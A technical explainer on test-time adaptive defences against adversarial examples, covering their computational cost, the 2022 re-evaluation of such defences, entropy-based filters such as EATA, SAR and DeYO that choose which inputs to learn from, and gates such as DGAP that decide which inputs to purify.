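# Skipping inputs to cut the cost of test-time adaptive defences, and how attackers exploit the skipping

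## What is a test-time adaptive defence, and why is it expensive?

A test-time adaptive defence protects a trained machine-learning model against deliberately manipulated inputs by running an optimisation while the model is in use. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier, called a static model, keeps the parameters it learned in training and computes each prediction in one go. An adaptive defence also cleans the incoming image of anything an attacker may have added, or adjusts the model itself. This extra work often makes a prediction tens or hundreds of times slower, so several groups have looked for inputs on which a system could skip it.

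The manipulated inputs are called adversarial examples. An attacker takes an image that the classifier gets right and adds a small, carefully computed change, and the classifier now gets it wrong, often with high confidence. For a classifier $f$ that gives a score to each class $k$, and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_k\,[f(x+\delta)]_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

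The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget. Evaluators usually can't find that perturbation, so they run the strongest attack they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would fool the classifier, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Many published defences reported high robust accuracy because they were tested with weak attacks.

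The computation a model needs can be counted in passes through the network. A forward pass runs the input through the network to produce the output. A backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients, which measure how some quantity would change if each pixel or parameter changed slightly. A static model needs one forward pass per prediction, whereas a defence that optimises by gradient descent needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, plus a final forward pass for the prediction.

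One more quantity is needed, prediction entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted class probabilities are:

$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\,\log p(\hat y_c).$$

Suppose there are three classes. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.11 (with natural logarithms), while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. Low entropy means a confident prediction. But the formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that puts 0.98 on the wrong class also scores 0.11.

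### Two families of defence

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods into two families. Purification methods alter the input and then pass it to an unchanged classifier. Model adaptation methods leave the input as it is and change the model's parameters, internal state or activations (the intermediate values passed between layers).

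A purifier that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021 is a simple example of the first family. It starts from the received image plus a little random noise. It computes the classifier's loss with each of the ten classes in turn treated as the true one, and adds up the ten losses. A backward pass then gives the direction to move each pixel to increase this sum. The defence moves every pixel by 4/255 in that direction and keeps the result within 8/255 of the received image. After 20 rounds of this, it classifies the final image. The method is meant to change wrong predictions while leaving right ones mostly alone, on the assumption that wrongly classified images have steeper gradients. One prediction takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes.

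An example of the second family is a defence that Chen and colleagues published in the same year. They assume that an adversarial input does little damage in the first layers and more in each later layer. Before test time, they learn a compressed description of each layer's activations. At test time, the defence compresses the activations, reconstructs them and measures the reconstruction error. To reduce this error, it adds an adjustable offset to each layer's output and runs several steps of gradient descent on all the offsets together. A final forward pass with the offsets in place produces the prediction. In the configuration that Croce and colleagues tested, the whole procedure took 5 forward and 4 backward passes.

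Both families are appealing because an adaptive defence could in principle leave natural images alone and respond to each attack as it comes, whereas a static model has to treat natural and attacked images alike. Optimisation at test time had also already worked for a related problem, where images differ from the training data for non-malicious reasons such as fog, blur or sensor noise. Methods for that problem are called test-time adaptation.

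### Tent and entropy minimisation

The basic form of test-time adaptation is Tent, short for "test entropy" (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). On corrupted images, a model's confident predictions are more often correct, so Tent tries to improve the model without labels by making its predictions more confident.

Tent updates only the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the activations to a common mean and spread and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. For each batch of test images, the forward pass computes means and spreads from that batch instead of using those from training, and the model outputs its predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the batch's entropy with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and an optimiser adjusts both slightly to reduce the entropy. Because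 this update comes after the prediction, it only helps the next batch. If the optimiser used a single prediction, it could reach zero entropy by putting all probability on the most likely class. Sharing the parameters across many images prevents this.

This needs one gradient per image, which is little computation by the standards of this field. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

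Tent assumes that confident predictions are usually correct, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), but nothing in the method checks this. The assumption mostly holds for natural images but fails badly for attacked ones. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) plots error rate against entropy on three image datasets. Clean images had few errors at low entropy, but images attacked by projected gradient descent (many small steps that each raise the classifier's loss) had high error rates even at very low entropy. Across several kinds of attack, stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy, as one would expect from an optimiser that keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped.

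### The 2022 case study

By 2022, several adaptive defences had reported impressive results. Croce and colleagues tested nine of them, seven purifiers and two model-adaptation methods, using an attack tailored to each. They also compared each defence's running time with that of the underlying static model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Defence | Family | Inference time | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model alone |
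|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising layer (SODEF) | Model adaptation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Learned purifier with one gradient step | Purification | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Anti-adversary | Purification | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | Purification | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' purifier | Purification | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' activation offsets | Model adaptation | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
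| Score-based generative purifier | Purification | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Contrastive purifier | Purification | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Self-supervised purifier | Purification | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The activation-offset row uses a budget of 2/255, smaller than the other rows. Its "claimed" figure is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test; Chen and colleagues had reported 50%. Croce and colleagues tested the contrastive purifier on batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence slightly.

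Every defence proved less robust than claimed. Where the static model was already robust, the defence added nothing, and in four cases the defended model did worse than the undefended one. Some of these losses were only one or two points, which are safer to read as no gain because several of the tests used only 1,000 images, but AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to dismiss.

The only large improvement in the table is the score-based purifier's, from zero to 33.7%, and it needs careful interpretation because the purifier's static model had no robustness at all. In the slides for their conference talk, Croce and colleagues say that defences added to such models may provide some robustness, but less than adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images. Adversarial training makes training slower but leaves each later prediction as fast as before.

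The anti-adversary defence is one example of a large claimed gain that wasn't real. It changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its own first guess, which doesn't alter the guess, so the defended and undefended classifiers give practically the same labels. The defence mainly flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that follow the loss gradient. An attack that uses only the labels got the same 66.6% from both classifiers. Other defences had looked good largely because their designers computed the attack against the static model and then tested the resulting images on the defended one.

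Most of the slowness comes from the number of passes. Wu and colleagues' defence makes 41 passes and took 46 times as long to run as the static model. The self-supervised purifier tries eleven budgets for its correction, with five steps per budget and two altered copies of the image per step, which makes 110 forward and 110 backward passes. But other factors matter too, since the activation-offset method needs only nine passes and still took 59 times as long. Croce and colleagues warn that architecture, hardware and code quality also affect these ratios.

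One response was to eliminate the test-time work. *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) uses the training data to compute, once, which directions in the last layer's features are most robust, then projects the final weights onto those directions. The resulting network runs exactly as fast as the original. The paper calls this an adaptive test-time defence, but nothing in it responds to the individual input, so it is hard to see how it differs from a slightly edited static model.

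### What current defences cost

In 2025 and 2026, purification mostly uses diffusion models, which are networks that learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence first adds noise to the input, then runs the denoising network step by step until a clean image comes out. The added noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's perturbation without wiping out the object in the picture. Denoising takes a lot of computation because every step is a pass through a large network.

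In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed several such purifiers on photographs from ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, using a single H100 processor. DiffPure, the 2022 method used as a baseline in most later work, took 4.13 seconds per image with 100 denoising steps. A later method that runs the diffusion model eight times took 46.98 seconds. NADD took 1.08 seconds with 29 steps. The advertised 47-fold speed-up is relative to the slowest of these methods, and NADD is a little under four times as fast as DiffPure.

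Other groups' timings of DiffPure vary widely. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 5.52 to 17.07 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on how much noise DiffPure adds, and 0.4 milliseconds for the competing method. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 81.54 seconds for DiffPure and 31.51 for the new purifier, using batches of 32 images on an A40 GPU. If those times are per batch, they come to roughly 2.5 seconds and 1 second per image. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the new purifier was slower than DiffPure. These timings are useful for comparing methods within one paper but are hardly comparable across papers.

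The fastest time given here for a diffusion-style defence is the 0.2 seconds per image claimed by *DBLP* (2025), which compresses the many denoising steps into a much quicker model. Newer methods don't always need less computation, however. *TARO* (2026) needs more than ordinary purification because it uses several denoisers at every optimisation step. It describes the increase as moderate, but raises energy use as a concern for deployed systems.

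R-TPT (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a current example of model adaptation. It defends CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions. R-TPT makes 64 altered views of each image, tunes the text prompt for one gradient step so that the confident views become more confident, and takes a weighted vote over all views. This takes 0.58 seconds per image. With 16 views it takes 0.20 seconds, and robust accuracy on one dataset only drops from 41.0% to 40.0%. *R-TPT* measures these accuracies using attacks on plain CLIP, arguing that real attackers won't know which defence is running, so they are weak evidence of how well the defence resists an attacker who does know.

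A delay of a fifth of a second is tolerable for some uses and far too long for others. For anyone who serves millions of predictions, even the low end of this range adds up to a lot of computation, nearly all of it spent on harmless inputs. This is the reason for a selection rule, a test that takes much less computation than the defence and decides which inputs the defence is applied to.

### Update filters and gates

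Selection rules do two quite different jobs, and the papers' vocabulary doesn't always keep them apart.

When a shared model keeps learning from its inputs, as under Tent, an update filter decides which inputs it learns from. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known filter in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. Their method runs the forward pass on every image but the backward pass only on images with low entropy that aren't near-repeats of what the model has recently learned from. Uncertain images produce unreliable gradients that can make the model worse, so skipping them both saves time and improves accuracy. Later methods adopted the low-entropy rule, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). Images that the filter rejects still get predictions from the shared model, so the filter affects only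 the model that later users get.

A gate decides whether to apply the defence to each input. If it skips an input, the static model classifies that input unchanged, and no other input is affected. To save computation, a designer might skip inputs the model classifies confidently, because on natural images those predictions are mostly right already and a defence might help more with the uncertain ones. Not every gate uses confidence. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) purifies a recording lightly and passes on the original unchanged if the detector's score barely moves. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) adds strong noise to an image and applies the defence only if CLIP's internal representation of the image changes a lot.

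Whether a skipping rule is a gate or a filter depends on whether the defence's changes to the model persist when the next input arrives, not on whether the defence uses purification or model adaptation. R-TPT, for example, adapts the model but handles every image separately, so no image can affect the prediction for another. A rule that skipped prompt tuning for some images would therefore be a gate.

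Update filters and skipping gates therefore treat confident predictions in opposite ways. If an image has an entropy of 0.11, an update filter in the style of Niu and colleagues selects it and gives it extra weight in the update, while an entropy-based gate skips purification. If the entropy is 1.08, the filter leaves the image out of the update and the gate sends it to the purifier. An attacked image can also have low entropy if the model confidently misclassifies it, as Ma and colleagues describe. The filter then lets the shared model learn from the attacked image, and the gate lets it through undefended.

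## How do adapting models choose which inputs to learn from?

The update filter of Niu and colleagues is part of EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation), which adjusts the same parameters as Tent. Before each update, EATA computes a score $S(x)$ for each image from the prediction the model has already made. The score multiplies the image's entropy in the loss, so a higher score gives the image more influence on the update, and a score of zero gives it none. The score is the product of an entropy term and a redundancy term.

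### The entropy test

The entropy term is

$$S^{ent}(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - E(x)} & \text{if } E(x) < E_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad E_0 = 0.4\,\ln C .$$

Here $E(x)$ is the prediction entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. The threshold $E_0$ is 40% of $\ln C$, the highest entropy possible with $C$ classes. It is 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

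Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest. The entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln(0.1/9) \approx 0.545$, which is below the cut-off of 0.92, so EATA keeps the image and gives it a weight of $e^{0.376} \approx 1.46$. If the top probability is 0.7 instead, the entropy is 1.27 and EATA skips the image. When the remaining probability is spread evenly, the entropy cut-off corresponds to a top probability of about 0.8.

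Uncertain predictions pass the threshold more easily when the uncertainty is between only a few classes. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and passes. On ImageNet, an even split over 15 classes also passes ($\ln 15 \approx 2.71$).

To see why uncertain images might do harm, consider what an entropy-lowering step does to the class scores. The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to the score $z_k$ of class $k$ is

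$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H).$$

Gradient descent moves against this derivative, so it raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. For the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, $H$ is 1.08 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.34. The step raises the leading class most, raises the runner-up slightly and lowers the last. It therefore reinforces whichever class is ahead, and when the lead is this small, that class is often wrong.

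Niu and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise at the third of five severity levels. They sorted the images by entropy, adapted the model on only a portion from one end of the list, and measured accuracy on all of them. Low-entropy images helped more than high-entropy ones, and images with very high entropy reduced accuracy. They suggest unreliable gradients as a possible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

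### The redundancy test

Many of the images that pass the entropy test resemble each other and would produce similar gradients. Comparing each new prediction with every earlier one would take too much time and memory. EATA instead keeps one running average $m$ of its predictions for the images it has learned from. If $\bar y^t$ is the average prediction in batch $t$, then

$$m^t = \alpha\,\bar y^t + (1-\alpha)\,m^{t-1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1,$$

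with $m^1 = \bar y^1$. The latest batch therefore makes up a tenth of the average, and older batches gradually fade out of it. A new image passes if the cosine similarity between its prediction $f(x)$ and the running average is low enough:

$$S^{div}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{f(x)\cdot m^{t-1}}{\|f(x)\|\,\|m^{t-1}\|} < \epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a similarity threshold (0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet), not an attacker's perturbation budget. The combined score is $S(x) = S^{ent}(x)\cdot S^{div}(x)$.

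If the running average is perfectly even, with 0.1 on each class, its dot product with the earlier prediction of 0.9 on one class is 0.1. The lengths of the prediction and average vectors are 0.90 and 0.32, so the similarity is 0.35 and the image passes with a final score of 1.46. If the same class has been common lately and makes up 0.2 of the average, with the other nine at 0.089 each, the similarity rises to 0.63 and EATA skips the image. EATA starts skipping the image when the class makes up about 12% of the average, only slightly more than its even share of 10%.

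This test never compares the images themselves. Two photographs of very different dogs count as repeats if the model confidently labels both as dogs and has recently learned from many dogs. (The average also depends on what everybody sends, so an attacker can try to shift it.)

The redundancy test also skips some uncertain inputs that the entropy threshold lets through. If the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes, a prediction split between two of ten classes has a similarity of 0.45 to it, so EATA skips the input. A completely certain prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand. Both values are just below their respective thresholds, so predictions that are much less certain fail the test unless their classes have been rare.

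### What each test adds to accuracy

Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, adding the terms one at a time. The table gives the error in per cent.

| Selection | Severity level 3 | Severity level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equivalent to Tent) | 45.3 | 71.6 |
| Entropy term | 43.0 | 65.7 |
| Entropy and redundancy terms | 42.6 | 65.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the entropy term. The redundancy term mainly saves backward passes, although its 0.7-point gain at level 5 is larger than the 0.2-point standard deviation Niu and colleagues found when they ran EATA on ten random orderings of the images.

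The entropy term both skips images and weights the rest, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects. Every weight is above 1, so EATA may do better only because it takes larger steps. Niu and colleagues checked this by running Tent with up to ten times its usual learning rate. At level 5, Tent's error rose from 71.6% to 87.1%. At level 3, the best learning rate gave 43.9%, still worse than EATA's 42.6%, so larger steps alone don't explain the gain.

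They also tried thresholds between 20% and 55% of the maximum entropy, and 40% to 50% worked best. Lower thresholds left the model with too few images to learn from, and higher ones let it learn from too many harmful images. They made this comparison on level-5 Gaussian noise, the corruption with the largest gain in the ablation, and then used 40% everywhere else.

EATA also penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for uncorrupted images. This penalty keeps the model from forgetting how to classify those images, but it doesn't explain the gains on corrupted ones. Without it, the error on level-5 Gaussian noise was 64.9%, almost the same as with it.

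In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the ablation and found a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 33.4% with no filter to 49.6% with the entropy term and 50.4% with both. The table's caption names a ResNet-50, but the paper elsewhere reports 33.4% for a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, so these results are probably for the transformer.

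### When the filter isn't enough to keep the model stable

The standard tests of EATA and Tent use batches of 64 images that all have the same type of corruption, with the classes in random order. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used less favourable conditions, with mixed corruptions, one image at a time, or images sorted by class. When the images were sorted by class, EATA's accuracy on an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.9%, compared with 18.0% for the same model without adaptation.

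Much of the damage came from batch normalisation, which goes wrong when the batch is unrepresentative. Models that normalise each image separately were more stable, but entropy minimisation could still make them collapse, meaning they assigned every image to the same class. As a model started to collapse, its gradients suddenly became very large and then shrank almost to zero.

No single threshold works for skipping images with large gradients, because normal gradient sizes differ too much between models and corruptions. Computing the gradient also takes the computation that a filter should save. Entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln C$, and keeping only low-entropy images also removes some of those with large gradients. The new method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), therefore keeps EATA's entropy threshold of $0.4 \ln C$ but not its weights or its redundancy test.

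Some confident images also have large gradients, and these get through. SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to them by minimising the highest entropy in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters $\Theta$:

$$\min_\Theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} E(x;\Theta+\delta), \qquad \rho = 0.05 .$$

SAR computes the gradient and moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It computes a second gradient at that point, then returns to the original parameters and applies the second gradient to them. This steers the model towards flat regions of the loss, where a bad update changes the predictions less.

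As a last resort, SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average falls below a small value, because a collapsed model makes extremely confident predictions. The entropy filter is useless against collapse because all the images have low entropy and pass, even though the model is wrong about nearly every one.

In SAR's ablation, the filter helped on average but didn't reliably prevent a collapse. With images in class order, and averaged over fifteen level-5 corruptions, plain entropy minimisation reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 24.6%. The filter raised it to 31.7%, and adding the sharpness step raised it to 37.0%. On fog, the ResNet scored 33.6% without adaptation, 2.4% with the filter and 49.3% with the sharpness step added. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 47.6% with plain entropy minimisation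 to 53.1% with the filter, 54.5% with the sharpness step added and 58.2% with the reset rule as well. Almost all of the gain from the reset rule came from snow and frost. SAR's extended version, described in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), keeps the filter and adds penalties on the model's internal features to stop those from collapsing too.

EATA and SAR both use a fixed entropy threshold, so the number of images that pass depends on how badly corrupted the images are. An alternative is to compare each image with the mean entropy of its batch. For example, if a heavily corrupted batch of four images has entropies of 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 over ten classes, the fixed threshold of 0.92 rejects all of them, while the batch mean of 1.7 accepts the two with the lowest entropy. The model can then keep learning on heavily corrupted images, but it would learn from two of these four even if it had misclassified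 them all. On a clean batch, the batch mean is needlessly strict, since some images always lie above it however confident the predictions are. The comparison also fails for single images, whose entropy equals the mean.

### Confidence that comes from the background

Noise and blur make an image harder to recognise, but a model can also be confident for a bad reason. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) demonstrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. The background usually matches the bird in the training images, so a model can learn to rely on the background. Many test images have mismatched backgrounds, and researchers report accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background.

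In the combination with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy was the least accurate. Heat maps of the most confident predictions showed that correct ones relied mainly on the bird and wrong ones more on the background. Without adaptation, the model got 64.9% of the images in this combination right. Tent, which doesn't filter inputs, reduced this to 54.1%, while SAR and EATA, which do, reduced it to 53.4% and 52.4%.

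The paper explains the problem with a linear classifier that has two classes, +1 and −1. Let $v(x)$ be the features of an image, $\hat y$ the predicted class, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the average features of the test images in each class. Learning from an image is harmful if it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together, and this happens if

$$\hat y\, v(x)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-) < 0 .$$

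For example, suppose the model is confident that an image shows a waterbird ($\hat y = +1$). The image's shape feature is 0.2 and its background feature is 0.9. Among the test images, waterbirds score on average 0.5 higher than landbirds on shape but 0.4 lower on background, because the backgrounds no longer match. The sum is $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = -0.26$, so the image is harmful. Entropy can't reveal this, because it depends only on the final score, which adds the features together.

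The proposed remedy is DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and runs the model again. Shuffling destroys the shape of the object but preserves the local detail inside each patch. DeYO then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ has fallen:

$$\mathrm{PLPD}(x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\text{shuffled}}).$$

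If the probability of "waterbird" falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the bird's shape had little effect on the prediction, whereas a fall to 0.35 suggests that it had a large effect. DeYO learns only from images with both low entropy and a large enough fall, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy or a larger fall. Measuring the fall takes one extra forward pass per image.

With DeYO, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose to 73.9%. The improvement was even greater on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. Accuracy in its worst group rose from 20.1% without adaptation to 67.4% with DeYO, while EATA scored 18.0% and SAR 12.4%. DeYO helps less when backgrounds aren't the problem. Under the standard ImageNet-C conditions, it scored 48.6%, compared with EATA's 47.8%. DeYO can also be unstable. With images in class order, the vision transformer scored 36.0%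 on one type of noise, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points between runs, probably because some runs collapsed.

### Confidence that comes from the updates themselves

All of these filters measure confidence, and entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. Tan and colleagues measured this side effect with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident on a set of images but gets only 75% of them right has a gap of 15 points. During a long run over all fifteen corruptions, EATA's calibration error on a ResNet-50 was 14.3%, compared with 12.6% for the unadapted model. On a vision transformer it was 14.6%, compared with 7.5%. The entropy threshold is fixed, so more wrong predictions can pass as confidence rises further above accuracy.

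EATA's successor, EATA-C, keeps both tests but drops the exponential weight and changes what the model learns from the selected images. For each image, it makes a second prediction with a smaller network, obtained by randomly leaving out layers. It then trains the smaller network to agree with a blend of the two predictions, which rewards consistency more than confidence. EATA-C also lowers the entropy slightly if the two networks choose the same class and raises it if they choose different classes. On the ResNet-50, calibration error fell to 5.7% and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.5%. On the transformer, calibration error fell to 5.1% and accuracy rose from 62.6% to 66.7%.

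In EATA-C, the filter still saves computation but no longer improves accuracy. The transformer reached 66.4% when it learned from every image and 65.9% when it learned only from selected ones, and calibration was also slightly better without the filter. This suggests that much of the filter's benefit in EATA came from protecting the model against a fragile training objective, and that a sturdier objective needs less protection.

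### How often the selected images are right

Low entropy is only moderate evidence that a prediction is correct, and on some datasets it is hardly evidence at all. The most direct data come from *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model's predictions for the selected images with the true labels. The paper gives the selected images, and the correctly predicted ones among them, as percentages of the whole test set, so dividing the second percentage by the first gives the accuracy among the selected images. One of its datasets, Office-Home, has pictures of everyday objects in four visual styles.

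| Dataset | Method | Selected | Selected and correct | Accuracy among selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | EATA | 15.6 | 10.6 | 68 |
| ColoredMNIST | SAR | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62 |
| ColoredMNIST | DeYO | 18.8 | 14.4 | 77 |
| Office-Home | EATA | 29.7 | 14.5 | 49 |
| Office-Home | SAR | 31.8 | 18.9 | 59 |
| Office-Home | DeYO | 31.7 | 19.9 | 63 |
| ImageNet-C | EATA | 11.7 | 7.0 | 60 |
| ImageNet-C | SAR | 13.1 | 8.2 | 63 |
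| ImageNet-C | DeYO | 13.7 | 9.2 | 67 |

For PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the paper reports that the model, probably using DeYO, adapted on 28% of the test images and that "only 15% were correctly predicted". The 15% is almost certainly a share of all test images, like the figures in the table, which gives an accuracy of about 54% among the selected images. An accuracy of 15% among the selected images would contradict the paper's preceding statement that about 60–70% of them are usually predicted correctly.

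With EATA, the model classified 52% of all Office-Home images correctly, but only 49% of the images EATA selected. If both figures come from the same runs, selecting images at random would have worked about as well. EATA also reduced accuracy from the unadapted model's 59.1% to 52.3%, while Tent, which has no filter, reached 61.1%.

The filter does better on ImageNet-C. The 60% accuracy among EATA's selected images is well above the 42% and 45% that two ResNets reached on all images with EATA. However, a vision transformer reached 62%, and the table doesn't give separate figures for each model. The set-up also appears to differ from earlier work. EATA selected about 12% of the images here but about half in the original experiments, and the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 0.8% where the earlier papers report 18%, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other set-ups. None of these datasets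 contains attacked images.

Nguyen and colleagues respond with DualTTA, which tests how a prediction changes when the image is altered in two ways. It shuffles patches, as DeYO does, and it also changes the image's style by adding noise to the means and spreads of an early layer. If shuffling changes the prediction a lot and the style change doesn't, the prediction is probably right, and DualTTA lowers its entropy. In the opposite case, it raises the entropy to unlearn a probable mistake. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions classed as probably right were right, and 82% of those classed as probably wrong were wrong.

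Better selection didn't always produce a better model. DualTTA beat EATA by 2.7 points on one ResNet and by 0.6 points on the transformer, but lost by 3.6 points on the other ResNet. A model can evidently improve even when two in five of the images it learns from are mislabelled. One plausible reason is that ordinary mistakes are spread over many classes, so their gradients partly cancel out. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by aiming all the poisoned inputs at the same wrong class.

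## How does a defence decide that an input needs no treatment?

A gate can fail by letting an attacked input through undefended or by treating a harmless one. Unnecessary treatment wastes computation and may turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Most of the gates described here exist to protect accuracy on clean inputs, which purification lowers because it removes fine detail along with the attacker's perturbation. A gate with only this purpose can be slow. It could even run the whole defence and then choose between the defended and undefended predictions, which would save no computation. Of the four defences in this section, only Backdoor as Probe has speed among its main claims.

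The amount of treatment an input needs also varies. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) corrected attacked images by averaging CLIP's internal features over several noisy copies. When the amount of noise was varied, weakly attacked images did best with little noise and strongly attacked ones with more, while accuracy on clean images fell as the noise increased. Any fixed amount of noise is therefore too little for some inputs and too much for others, and most clean images probably do best with no treatment.

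### Confidence in the prediction

The simplest signal is the prediction entropy, because the static model's forward pass already provides it. High entropy might reveal an attack, because an attacker has to push an image across the boundary between two classes. Just past the boundary, the two classes have almost the same probability, so the entropy is high. Most clean images lie well inside their class, where the entropy is low.

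Common attacks, however, push inputs past the decision boundary, which fits the low entropies that Ma and colleagues found. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, looks for a small perturbation that raises the wrong class's score above the right one's by a chosen margin. Kayhan and Yan set this margin to 10 in their tests on fake speech. With two classes, that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99995 and the output an entropy of 0.0005. A threshold low enough to catch such an input would probably make the gate treat most clean inputs too.

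The four defences here use signals that can reveal an attack even when the prediction is confident. None relies on confidence alone, so their results don't show how well a gate that used only confidence would work.

### The change after a light purification

Kayhan and Yan's defence, DGAP (detection-guided adaptive purification), protects detectors of fake speech. A detector gives each recording a score $s$ for being genuine and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. The attacker slightly perturbs a fake that the detector would otherwise reject, raising its score above the threshold.

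DGAP's purifier is an image diffusion model, so it works on the spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned the model on about 55,000 spectrogram sections from genuine and fake speech. They included fakes because a purifier trained only on genuine speech might remove the artefacts that reveal a fake.

For each recording $v$, DGAP first runs a light purification, called the probe. It adds a little noise to the spectrogram, removes it with the diffusion model and converts the result back to sound. The detector then scores this copy $\hat v$ as well as the original, and DGAP computes the score gap

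$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat v).$$

It compares the gap with a threshold

$$\eta = \mu + \gamma\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on harmless recordings. If the gap exceeds the threshold, DGAP goes back to the original recording, purifies it at a much higher noise level and has the detector classify the result. Otherwise the detector classifies the original recording unchanged.

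Suppose the gap on harmless recordings has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\gamma$ is 1.5. The threshold is then 0.7. If the probe lowers a recording's score from 3.2 to 0.4, the gap is 2.8 and DGAP purifies the recording. If the score only falls to 3.0, the gap is 0.2 and the recording passes.

An attacked recording should have a large gap because the attacker tuned the perturbation to this detector, and even a little noise may disrupt it. A harmless recording already resembles the speech that the diffusion model learned from, so the probe should barely change it. Kayhan and Yan support this with a short derivation. Adding noise at level $t$ multiplies the difference between the spectrograms of an attacked recording and its original by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which shrinks as the noise increases. But the noise reduces every other difference between two recordings by the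 same factor, including the artefacts of fake speech. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that the gap separates attacked from harmless recordings, and the evidence for the gate comes from measurements.

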